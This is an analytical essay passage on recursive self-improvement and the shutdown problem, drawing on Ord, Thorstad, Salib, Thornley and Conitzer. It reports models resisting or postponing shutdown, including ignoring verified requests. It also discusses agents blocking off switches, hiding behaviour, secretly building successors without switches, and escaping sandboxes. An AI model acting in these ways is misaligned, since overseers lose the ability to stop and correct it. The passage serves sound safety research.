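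*Hyperagents* (2026) describes a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that can also rewrite its procedure for proposing changes. Rewriting that procedure could make later improvements easier to find, but wrongly accepting a change can damage the procedure that produces every later successor. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which contaminated test tasks led Hyperagents to add an instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code even after further rounds on clean tasks.

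## What follows for models of recursive self-improvement

In the AIDE² experiment, an agent that had become better at research showed no sign of having become better at writing successors. The classic argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that the two abilities improve together.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The argument then runs as follows, with the third step left implicit:

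1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any person could.
3. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it could therefore design one better than itself.
4. The new machine could do the same, and so on, until human intelligence was left far behind.

The third step may not hold. Thousands of people may have spent decades working on the first machine, and a machine could be a better designer than any one of them without being better than all of them together.

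David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) gives a more careful version with three premises. The first is that there will be AI of roughly human intelligence before long. The second is that if there is, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than any human. The third is that if there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people will be able to extend whatever method produces the first AI. The third depends on repeated improvement, which Chalmers defends with a *proportionality thesis*, the claim that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

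Both arguments therefore need a system that can make a successor better than itself, and a successor that can do the same. The size of each improvement matters too. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, the 73rd successor is over a thousand times as capable as the original system. If the improvements are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, every successor is still better than its maker, but none is more than about 21% more capable than the original.

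### Alexander's argument against an explosion

Alexander argues that successors should become less intelligent:

1. A system that designs a successor knows the successor's code.
2. A system that wants an intelligent successor will design one that believes no mathematical falsehoods, so it knows that the successor is truthful.
3. By the ordinal theorem, a system that knows both of these things scores higher than its successor.

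If the premises held at every hand-over, even one improvement would be impossible. Alexander concludes only that advanced AI does not make an intelligence explosion inevitable.

The first premise requires only that the maker have a program that would list what the successor knows. In support of it, Alexander cites Kurt Gödel's stronger claim that a creator knows all the properties of his creatures, because they have only those he gave them. That claim is untrue of a neural network. Its developers choose the data and the training procedure, but training then sets billions of numbers whose combined effect nobody can predict. A developer with those numbers and the software to run them still has the program the premise requires, so training a successor instead of writing it does not by itself exempt the maker from the theorem.

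Having many makers does not usually avoid the theorem either, though two makers can avoid it if each keeps part of the code secret from the other. Thousands of people and AI agents may contribute to a large model without any of them reading all the code, but their company stores all of it, so the first premise holds if we treat the company as the maker.

The second premise fails for present systems. Language models make false statements, including mathematical ones, so nobody can know that they are truthful. Their developers rely on tests instead. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 recent self-improving systems and found that 69% judge their improvements against something a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. Passing such a test does not show that everything the successor will ever conclude is true. The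 survey found no self-improving systems in economics, history, philosophy or clinical decision support. Models have a fair amount of knowledge about these fields, but no automatic check can distinguish good work from bad.

The premise can hold for a narrower system, such as a program that announces only theorems with checked proofs in Peano arithmetic. The theorem would then apply to a company that accepts set theory, but the company could still benefit from the program, which might prove more in an afternoon than the company's mathematicians could in a year.

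The third premise is a theorem, but when a successor has learned something new, Alexander applies the theorem only after giving the maker the same data. An intelligence explosion requires only that the line of agents as a whole becomes more capable, and new data can contribute to that whether the gain is attributed to the maker or the successor.

Even if ordinals do not measure intelligence, a line of fully trusted successors must end. But an intelligence explosion does not need infinitely many generations. Over the 73 generations in the example above, a line could become a thousand times as fast, with full trust at every hand-over, even if each successor could prove slightly less than its maker.

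### How growth models represent the same step

Growth models leave out what a maker knows about its successor. They represent a hand-over only by how much capability it adds and how long it takes. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a common model,

dx/dt = k·xʳ,

where x is capability, t is time and k is a constant. If r = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before by a fixed factor. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, and the curve has a vertical asymptote, which Ord calls a singularity.

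The value of r depends on two features of research, which the economist Charles Jones included in a growth model in 1995. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. Each time the technology doubles, the next doubling takes 2^β times as much research output, because people find the easiest ideas first.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and x measures how efficiently they use computing power. Doubling x then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same hardware can run. Combining this with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas gives r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, because the extra researchers more than make up for that difficulty, and fades if λ is less than β.

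The table shows one run of each kind. In both, the first doubling takes 12 months and λ is 0.8. In the fading run, β is 1.3, so r is 0.5. In the accelerating run, β is 0.3, so r is 1.5.

| Doubling | Fading run (months) | Accelerating run (months) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 17 | 8.5 |
| Third | 24 | 6 |
| Fourth | 34 | 4.2 |
| Tenth | 272 | 0.5 |
| All ten | 898 | 40 |

Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take 75 years in the fading run and just over three years in the accelerating run, which reaches its asymptote about a month later.

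Ord's main criticism of such models is that they treat improvement as continuous, whereas every successor takes time to build, which Ord calls the *generation time*. Suppose each generation takes a year and adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in four years. Capability grows extremely fast but is finite at every step, so there is never an asymptote, whereas the same rule would produce one in the continuous model.

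A singularity is still possible if the generation time shrinks. In an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, AI systems take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take four years. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows beyond every limit. The amount each generation adds matters surprisingly little. For example, generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite total, so they rule out a singularity however much each generation adds.

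Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. An AI system might rewrite the code around a model in seconds, but training a better model from scratch takes months, and developing a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades. Growth would become exponential once the generation time stopped falling, and later level off.

Even so, a minimum generation time may offer little protection. Suppose that in the accelerating run each generation doubles capability and none can take less than three months. The first ten doublings then take 49 months instead of 40. The next ten take 30 months instead of just over one, but by the time they begin, the system is already a thousand times as capable as it was at the start.

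### Where checking and lost strength enter

The time a maker spends checking its successor, whether by proof or by testing, is part of the generation time. Suppose every hand-over in Solomonoff's example also needs a one-month check that never gets faster, perhaps because people carry it out. Infinitely many checks would take forever, so there is no longer a singularity. The first ten doublings take 58 months instead of 48, and later ones take little more than a month each. A fixed checking time therefore limits the growth rate of the line of successors, but growth doesn't die out.

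Growth would eventually slow if each check took 10% longer than the last. By the fiftieth generation, one check would take about nine years, but capability would already have doubled 49 times. If faster successors could also do the checks, checking time might shrink along with the time for other steps.

Lost logical strength is harder to represent in these models. If x measures efficiency, a successor that can prove fewer theorems may still have a higher x than its maker. The loss then limits only the number of generations. A singularity in Ord's discrete model requires infinitely many generations, but a line of fully trusted successors has to end, so it cannot produce a singularity. It could still produce the ten doublings in the table.

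If each hand-over also loses some of what x measures, we can subtract a term from the growth equation:

dx/dt = k·xʳ − d·x.

Suppose x starts at 1, k is 10% and d is 1% per generation. With r = 0.5, growth stops at x = 100, where the losses equal the gains. With r = 1.5, the gains exceed the losses from the start and the gap widens as x rises, so growth still accelerates. A small constant rate of loss therefore caps growth that was already fading but does not stop growth that was accelerating.

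### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

The accelerating run assumes that r stays at 1.5 through all ten doublings. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect accelerating growth to last until AI systems are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad considers the prediction that growth will last that long an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and finds Chalmers's evidence thin.

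Chalmers argues that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when there were many easy discoveries to make, and that the difference may not have been small. Both replies are convincing. Ord agrees that growth over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless we already know the form of the curve, though this point also weakens arguments that extrapolate from past slowdowns.

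Thorstad's best-documented objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years rose eighteenfold.

Thorstad acknowledges that growth models already include this effect as β, so its size is what matters. Transistor numbers doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling needed about 14% more research effort than the one before. If AI systems running on the chips did the research, each doubling would allow twice as many of them to run. On these figures, growth in Ord's model would accelerate, as long as the AI systems could do everything the research required.

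The same figures weaken Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Bostrom's 2014 model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort divided by *recalcitrance*, the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, citing the history of computer hardware. Thorstad objects that the effort needed to double the number of transistors went up. But a doubling at the end of the period added about two million times as many transistors as one at the start, so the effort per transistor fell far.

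A stronger objection is that transistor counts are a poor measure of intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance. Ord points out that such comparisons depend on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

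The disagreement is then about how much research an AI system can do with better hardware. If twice the hardware means twice as many useful researchers, the chip figures support acceleration. If research ability rises only by a fixed amount with each doubling of hardware, it will eventually fall behind the 14% increase in difficulty, and growth will fade. The first assumption seems more plausible for work that many researchers can share, and the second for a discovery that depends on one very good idea.

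Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If an AI system can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Manufacturing and energy supply may be especially hard to speed up, and physical laws set further limits. This is a good argument against a singularity, but a much weaker one against dangerous growth. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, even if the shape of the growth curve stayed the same.

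### A theorem about diminishing returns

*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, successive gains in capability must eventually become small. Majumdar defines a system's capability as the probability that it can solve a task drawn at random from a fixed set. The proof assumes that each task's probability of being drawn never changes and that each system can still solve every task its predecessor could. Capability then never falls and cannot exceed 100%, so the gains total at most 100 percentage points and must tend to zero.

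This limits how often large gains can occur. For example, at most ten successors can each gain ten percentage points or more. It does not limit how soon the gains come, so a single successor could go from 1% to 99%. It also does not cover a line of successors that loses the ability to do some tasks, or one whose members face tasks that their makers never attempted.

Gains that shrink on this scale can also be growing on another. A system that improves from 99% to 99.9% and then to 99.99% gains 0.9 percentage points and then 0.09, but each step makes its failures ten times rarer. Ord uses a similar example to show that the average time between failures could become infinite when a system merely reached 100% on its tasks.

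The logical results in Majumdar's title play no part in the proof about gains. They include Löb's theorem, Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, and J. Barkley Rosser's strengthened version of Gödel's theorem, which shows that every consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic leaves some sentence unsettled. Every system in the line therefore leaves some logical task unsolved. The next system may solve that task and leave a different one, and the unsolved tasks may be so rare that they hardly affect capability. Majumdar's theories also grow stronger from one system to the next, whereas the theories in a line of fully trusted successors grow weaker.

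### Measurements at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently measured how quickly Anthropic is improving its Claude models. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that scores on an index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty.

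The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, but even if the estimate were right, the whole research process could be only about twice as fast. This would happen if AI made researchers 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest. The rest would then be the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes, although METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months.

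People remain in control of AI development and use the models mainly as research assistants. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The makers judge a new model by tests and do not have to stop when it is ready. Alexander's theorem is about a lone maker that proves its successor truthful and then stops, so it does not apply.

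Growth models apply, but a single doubling of the rate fits several of them. Anthropic may be early in a period of accelerating progress, or AI assistance may have given it a lasting speed-up that will not grow much further. To tell these apart, we would need to know whether each new model shortens the time to the next one, and by how much. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

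## What follows for shutdown

A hand-over ends with the maker stopping, which raises the questions of whether a line of successors has to end, whether a maker would switch itself off for its successor, and whether people can still switch off later agents.

### Must the line stop?

A line of fully trusted successors cannot go on forever, but its last agent can keep working. In the line that started in T₁₀ and reached Peano arithmetic after ten hand-overs, the last agent may find no successor it can accept, but it can still run the warehouse for as long as it has electricity.

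An agent that knows no notations scores 0, the lowest possible score. By Alexander's theorem, it cannot fully trust any successor, because the successor would need a score below 0. It could still keep operating and do practical work, such as driving a forklift.

Designers who want a line of agents to expire would do better with a simple counter that allows ten hand-overs than with the theorem. If every agent stopped after a year, whether or not it had a successor, a line that started in T₁₀ and used only these theories would last at most 11 years. But an agent that reasons in T_ω could choose a successor that reasons in T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, and its line could last just over a million years.

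### Would a maker switch itself off?

A maker that maximises expected value will hand over to its successor if it expects this to produce at least as much net value as carrying on. The maker's survival matters only because of what the maker would achieve by continuing.

In the earlier example with a deadline in 200 hours, carrying on was worth 800 calculation-hours and an unproved B was worth 1,155 if it worked, so A had to be about 69% confident that B would work before handing over. But B might work perfectly and pursue different goals. If q is A's confidence that B shares its goals, and L is the loss if B does not, A should hand over when 1,155q − L(1 − q) is at least 800.

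| Loss if B's goals differ (in calculation-hours) | Confidence A needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 2,000 | 89% |
| 100,000 | 99.65% |

This assumes that A values the calculations regardless of who does them. If A values only the calculations that A completes, B's work is worth nothing to A, and no level of confidence is enough.

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. People worry about advanced AI because a capable system can have almost any goal, most goals give it a reason to gather resources and protect itself, and nobody knows how to give it exactly the goals they intend. Salib argues that these reasons apply equally when the maker is an AI.

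Suppose A's training rewarded it for making paper clips. A could train B with a copy of that reward, but if each agent is rewarded only for the clips it makes itself, A and B will compete for metal. A could instead have B share a single reward with it, but B might still learn a different goal. A may have come to value bending wire, while B discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. B would then make more clips but fail by A's standards. Making exact copies doesn't necessarily help either, since copies with a goal such as "maximise the metal that I bend" would be rivals.

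Salib gives a real example of this kind of mistake. Researchers rewarded an AI system for opening chests, each of which needed a key, in a setting with more chests than keys. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. A cannot avoid the problem by copying its learned goals into B, because those goals are spread across billions of parameters that A cannot read any better than people can.

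An AI system would therefore pause if it recognised this danger before it could solve the problem. Salib thinks recognising the danger is easier than self-improvement, which in turn is easier than aligning the result. Progress should then stall for a time at roughly human level, at least if the AI systems get to decide. Salib grants that a maker might gladly accept replacement by a successor perfectly aligned with its highest priorities.

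One objection is that an agent could modify itself in place, check each small change and keep a backup. Salib, posting on the Alignment Forum as petersalib, replies that if a change altered the agent's goals, the changed agent would not want to restore the old ones. This is a good reply if the changed agent controls the backup. A small, separate program could control the backup instead, though it would have to detect the change.

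Many improvements also pose little risk to an agent's goals. If A proves that B gives the same answers in 30 units of memory, those answers pose no new risk to A's goals. Salib concedes that slightly faster processors are unlikely to cause trouble, and suggests counting a change as self-improvement only if it could plausibly alter a system's goals in unplanned ways. This definition makes the argument more convincing but much narrower. Salib expects the safer changes to bring smaller gains, and warns that a very large increase in speed might change an agent's priorities.

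Partial trust is a bigger problem for the argument. Salib shows that A cannot be sure of B's goals, but A can accept some risk. How much risk is acceptable also depends on what happens if A does nothing. If A sees a 50% chance that its developers will immediately replace it with an agent that does nothing A values, carrying on is worth only 400 calculation-hours. If a B with different goals would cause no loss, A then needs only 35% confidence that B shares its goals.

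Some agents may not care about preserving their goals. A system that just does the task in front of it might write a successor because somebody asked it to. If only some AI systems refuse to improve themselves, the others will produce the successors. Salib argues that AI systems could resist self-improvement together, because programs can cooperate more easily than people. But a single willing system could start a line of successors. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* adds that developers will have their systems build successors anyway.

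There is a little evidence about how models respond to being replaced. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which language models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models with a stronger instruction to allow shutdown. When they added that a more capable system would replace the model, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they instead explained how to comply, so the models may only have needed clearer instructions. The models also did not have to build the replacement or judge its goals.

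### Does the off switch survive a hand-over?

Even if A willingly stops for B, people may not be able to stop B. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The paper's three theorems show why this is difficult.

The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to block it or try to get it pressed. Suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, and expects a 50% chance that the button will be pressed. Leaving the button alone is worth 7. If blocking the button reduces the chance of a press to 10%, blocking is worth 9.4, so the agent will block it. If the agent valued shutdown more than staying on, it would try to get the button pressed. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are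 consistent in certain ways, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, and that it does not mind interfering with the button for its own sake.

An agent could avoid this by having no preference between staying on and shutting down, but the second theorem shows that a useful agent can rarely lack that preference. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts to fewer when the lives are the same length. If it can compare every pair of outcomes and its preferences are transitive, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs that match a short life with a long one.

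The third theorem is about patience. An agent that would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 later may also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. Making the agent less patient reduces how much it will give up to control the shutdown button, but also makes it less useful.

Thornley considers training agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, but doubts that anyone could tell whether the dislike was general and strong enough. An agent trained not to block the button might still hide its behaviour, make threats or create a version of itself that ignores the button.

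Thorstad objects that a request to shut down changes the situation. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it, and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about what people want would treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that carrying on could do serious harm, so Thornley's theorems do not show that it would ignore a warning of catastrophe. This is a fair point about an agent whose attitudes are well known from long experience, but it is less reassuring about a new successor, which might not have inherited its maker's concern for people.

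*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) therefore explicitly requires inheritance. A *corrigible* agent cooperates when people try to correct it or turn it off, and it creates new agents only if they are corrigible too. Thornley's shutdown problem does not include the condition on new agents, so an agent could meet the problem's requirements and still build a successor with no off switch.

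Soares and colleagues show how a natural solution fails on exactly this point. It gives the agent one utility function for normal work and another that rewards a proper shutdown. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives its shutdown score plus a top-up, which makes the expected total the same as if nobody had pressed it:

top-up = expected normal score without a press − expected shutdown score with a press.

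The agent then gains nothing by giving something up to change the chance that the shutdown button is pressed. But it might have to choose between a version of B with a working off switch and one without, where including the switch would slightly delay the work.

| | B with an off switch | B without one |
|---|---|---|
| Normal score without a press | 100 | 101 |
| Shutdown score with a press | 10 | −1,000,000 |
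| Top-up | 90 | 1,000,101 |
| Total with a press | 100 | 101 |

The agent leaves out the switch because the top-up cancels any penalty, and it would do so for even the smallest gain in the normal score. A version by Stuart Armstrong avoids this failure, but its agents act as if they held false beliefs and so take bad gambles.

The top-up also makes the agent plan as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It will build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected score rises from 5 to 10.

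Requiring A to put preserving the switch above everything else would not work either, because A might then spend all of its 1,000 hours rechecking B's switch. Soares and colleagues leave open how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving the switch.

Thornley has proposed agents that have no preferences between lives of different lengths. Such an agent would have no reason to give anything up for a longer life, but Thorstad points out that it may perform badly. If it could collect one coin in a short life or 1,000 in a long one, it would ideally choose each length half the time. A commenter on a forum post also titled *The shutdown problem*, which discusses this proposal, imagines one of these agents secretly building a successor that has no shutdown button. People could fight the successor more easily if they knew about it, so the agent might prefer secrecy even though it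 did not care how long it lasted itself.

A proof that B reasons soundly does not help establish that B will shut down, because soundness constrains B's conclusions and not its actions. B could correctly conclude that someone with the authority to press the button has pressed it and wants B to stop, and then keep moving stock. Conversely, an agent that wrongly believed Peano arithmetic was inconsistent could still have a switch that cut its power regardless of its beliefs.

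A would have to prove something about B's actions, such as "B halts within a second of a valid request and accepts only successors that do the same". If B judges its own successors by proof, A runs into the Löbian obstacle again, because it has to trust B's proofs. A simpler approach is to give B a fixed stopping routine that it cannot bypass, and have B accept only programs that contain an exact copy of the routine and of this rule. A can check this without proving that B's theory is sound, and the rest of the program can still improve. But the routine stops only the program that contains it. Machines that B has started elsewhere, or programs it has written but does not count as successors, may keep running.

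Current models that obey shutdown requests in one setting do not always obey them in another. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of agents at work and gave seven models a way to check each request's signature. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 0.9% of the time on the coding tasks and 11.7% on the command-line tasks. Some models kept working even after confirming that a request was genuine. Kimi K3 postponed one shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it.

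Without the signature check, the models had to guess which requests to obey. On the command-line tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23% of genuine requests when it could not check signatures and none when it could. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake requests in files and other data that the models read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, while Fable 5 stopped for one. A successor therefore needs to inherit both a willingness to stop and a way to recognise who may stop it. The tests covered only the models' own responses, and no model had to build a successor.

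### Agents that want to be shut down

Another approach is to make shutdown the agent's goal. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), work from 2016 showed how to do this. If every reward is negative except a reward of zero after shutdown, an optimal agent that knows its environment will shut down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

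Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making such an agent useful by putting obstacles between it and shutdown. Its developers could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open the safe once the agent had done enough work. If the agent learned to hack, it would open the safe itself and shut down, so its goal would act as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

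*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea with two sandboxes, one inside the other. The agent's first goal is to shut down, and its second is to do useful work. The inner sandbox is just weak enough that an agent with any worrying ability could escape it, and the shutdown button is immediately outside. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. For example, to guard against unrestricted internet access, developers could set up a public web page that shuts the agent down when anyone visits it.

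The best-known objection is that the agent might behave badly so that people would switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson suggest responding to bad behavior with a slow shutdown, which keeps the agent running for a while with too little computing power to cause trouble. Doing its work would then be the quicker way to reach its goal.

A more relevant worry is that an agent that wants to be shut down might build a successor to make sure it stays off. Once the agent has stopped, it can't check that it will stay off or try again if something went wrong, so Conitzer warns that it might first release other powerful AI systems to do this. Goldstein and Robinson answer a similar worry, that the agent might disempower humanity before shutting down. They argue that people might notice and stop the attempt, so the agent would do better simply to press the shutdown button.

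This reply depends on the probabilities. Suppose pressing the button works 99.9% of the time, and a successor standing guard would raise this to 99.99%. If people have a 1% chance of noticing the successor being built and taking the button away, building it lowers the chance of success to about 99.0%. If that chance is only 0.01%, building it raises the chance of success to about 99.98%, so the agent should build it. Conitzer would therefore make the button extremely simple, fast and reliable, and include a quick and graceful shutdown in the agent's goal.

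Conitzer also lists what a proof of safety would have to assume. For every dangerous level of ability, including the ability to release other AI systems, a weaker agent must already be able to reach the button. Developers must test that weaker agent before building a dangerous one, and the weaker agent must press the button immediately. The developers must then stop building stronger agents, though they might be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

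A shutdown-seeking agent might also build helpers to finish its work sooner, and the helpers might not want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the agent would face the same dangers as people who build AI, so it would want safe helpers and might give them the goal of shutting down too. This reply is only partly convincing, because the agent has reason to avoid helpers that might keep it running but no reason to care what they do to people after it shuts down.

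A hand-over makes the problem worse, because it ends with the maker shutting down. A shutdown-seeking A would get the shutdown it wanted by handing over to any B, however bad, so A's approval would not be evidence that B was good. People would have to test B themselves and let A shut down only if B passed. A would then have a reason to build a B that passed the test, whether or not it was a good successor.
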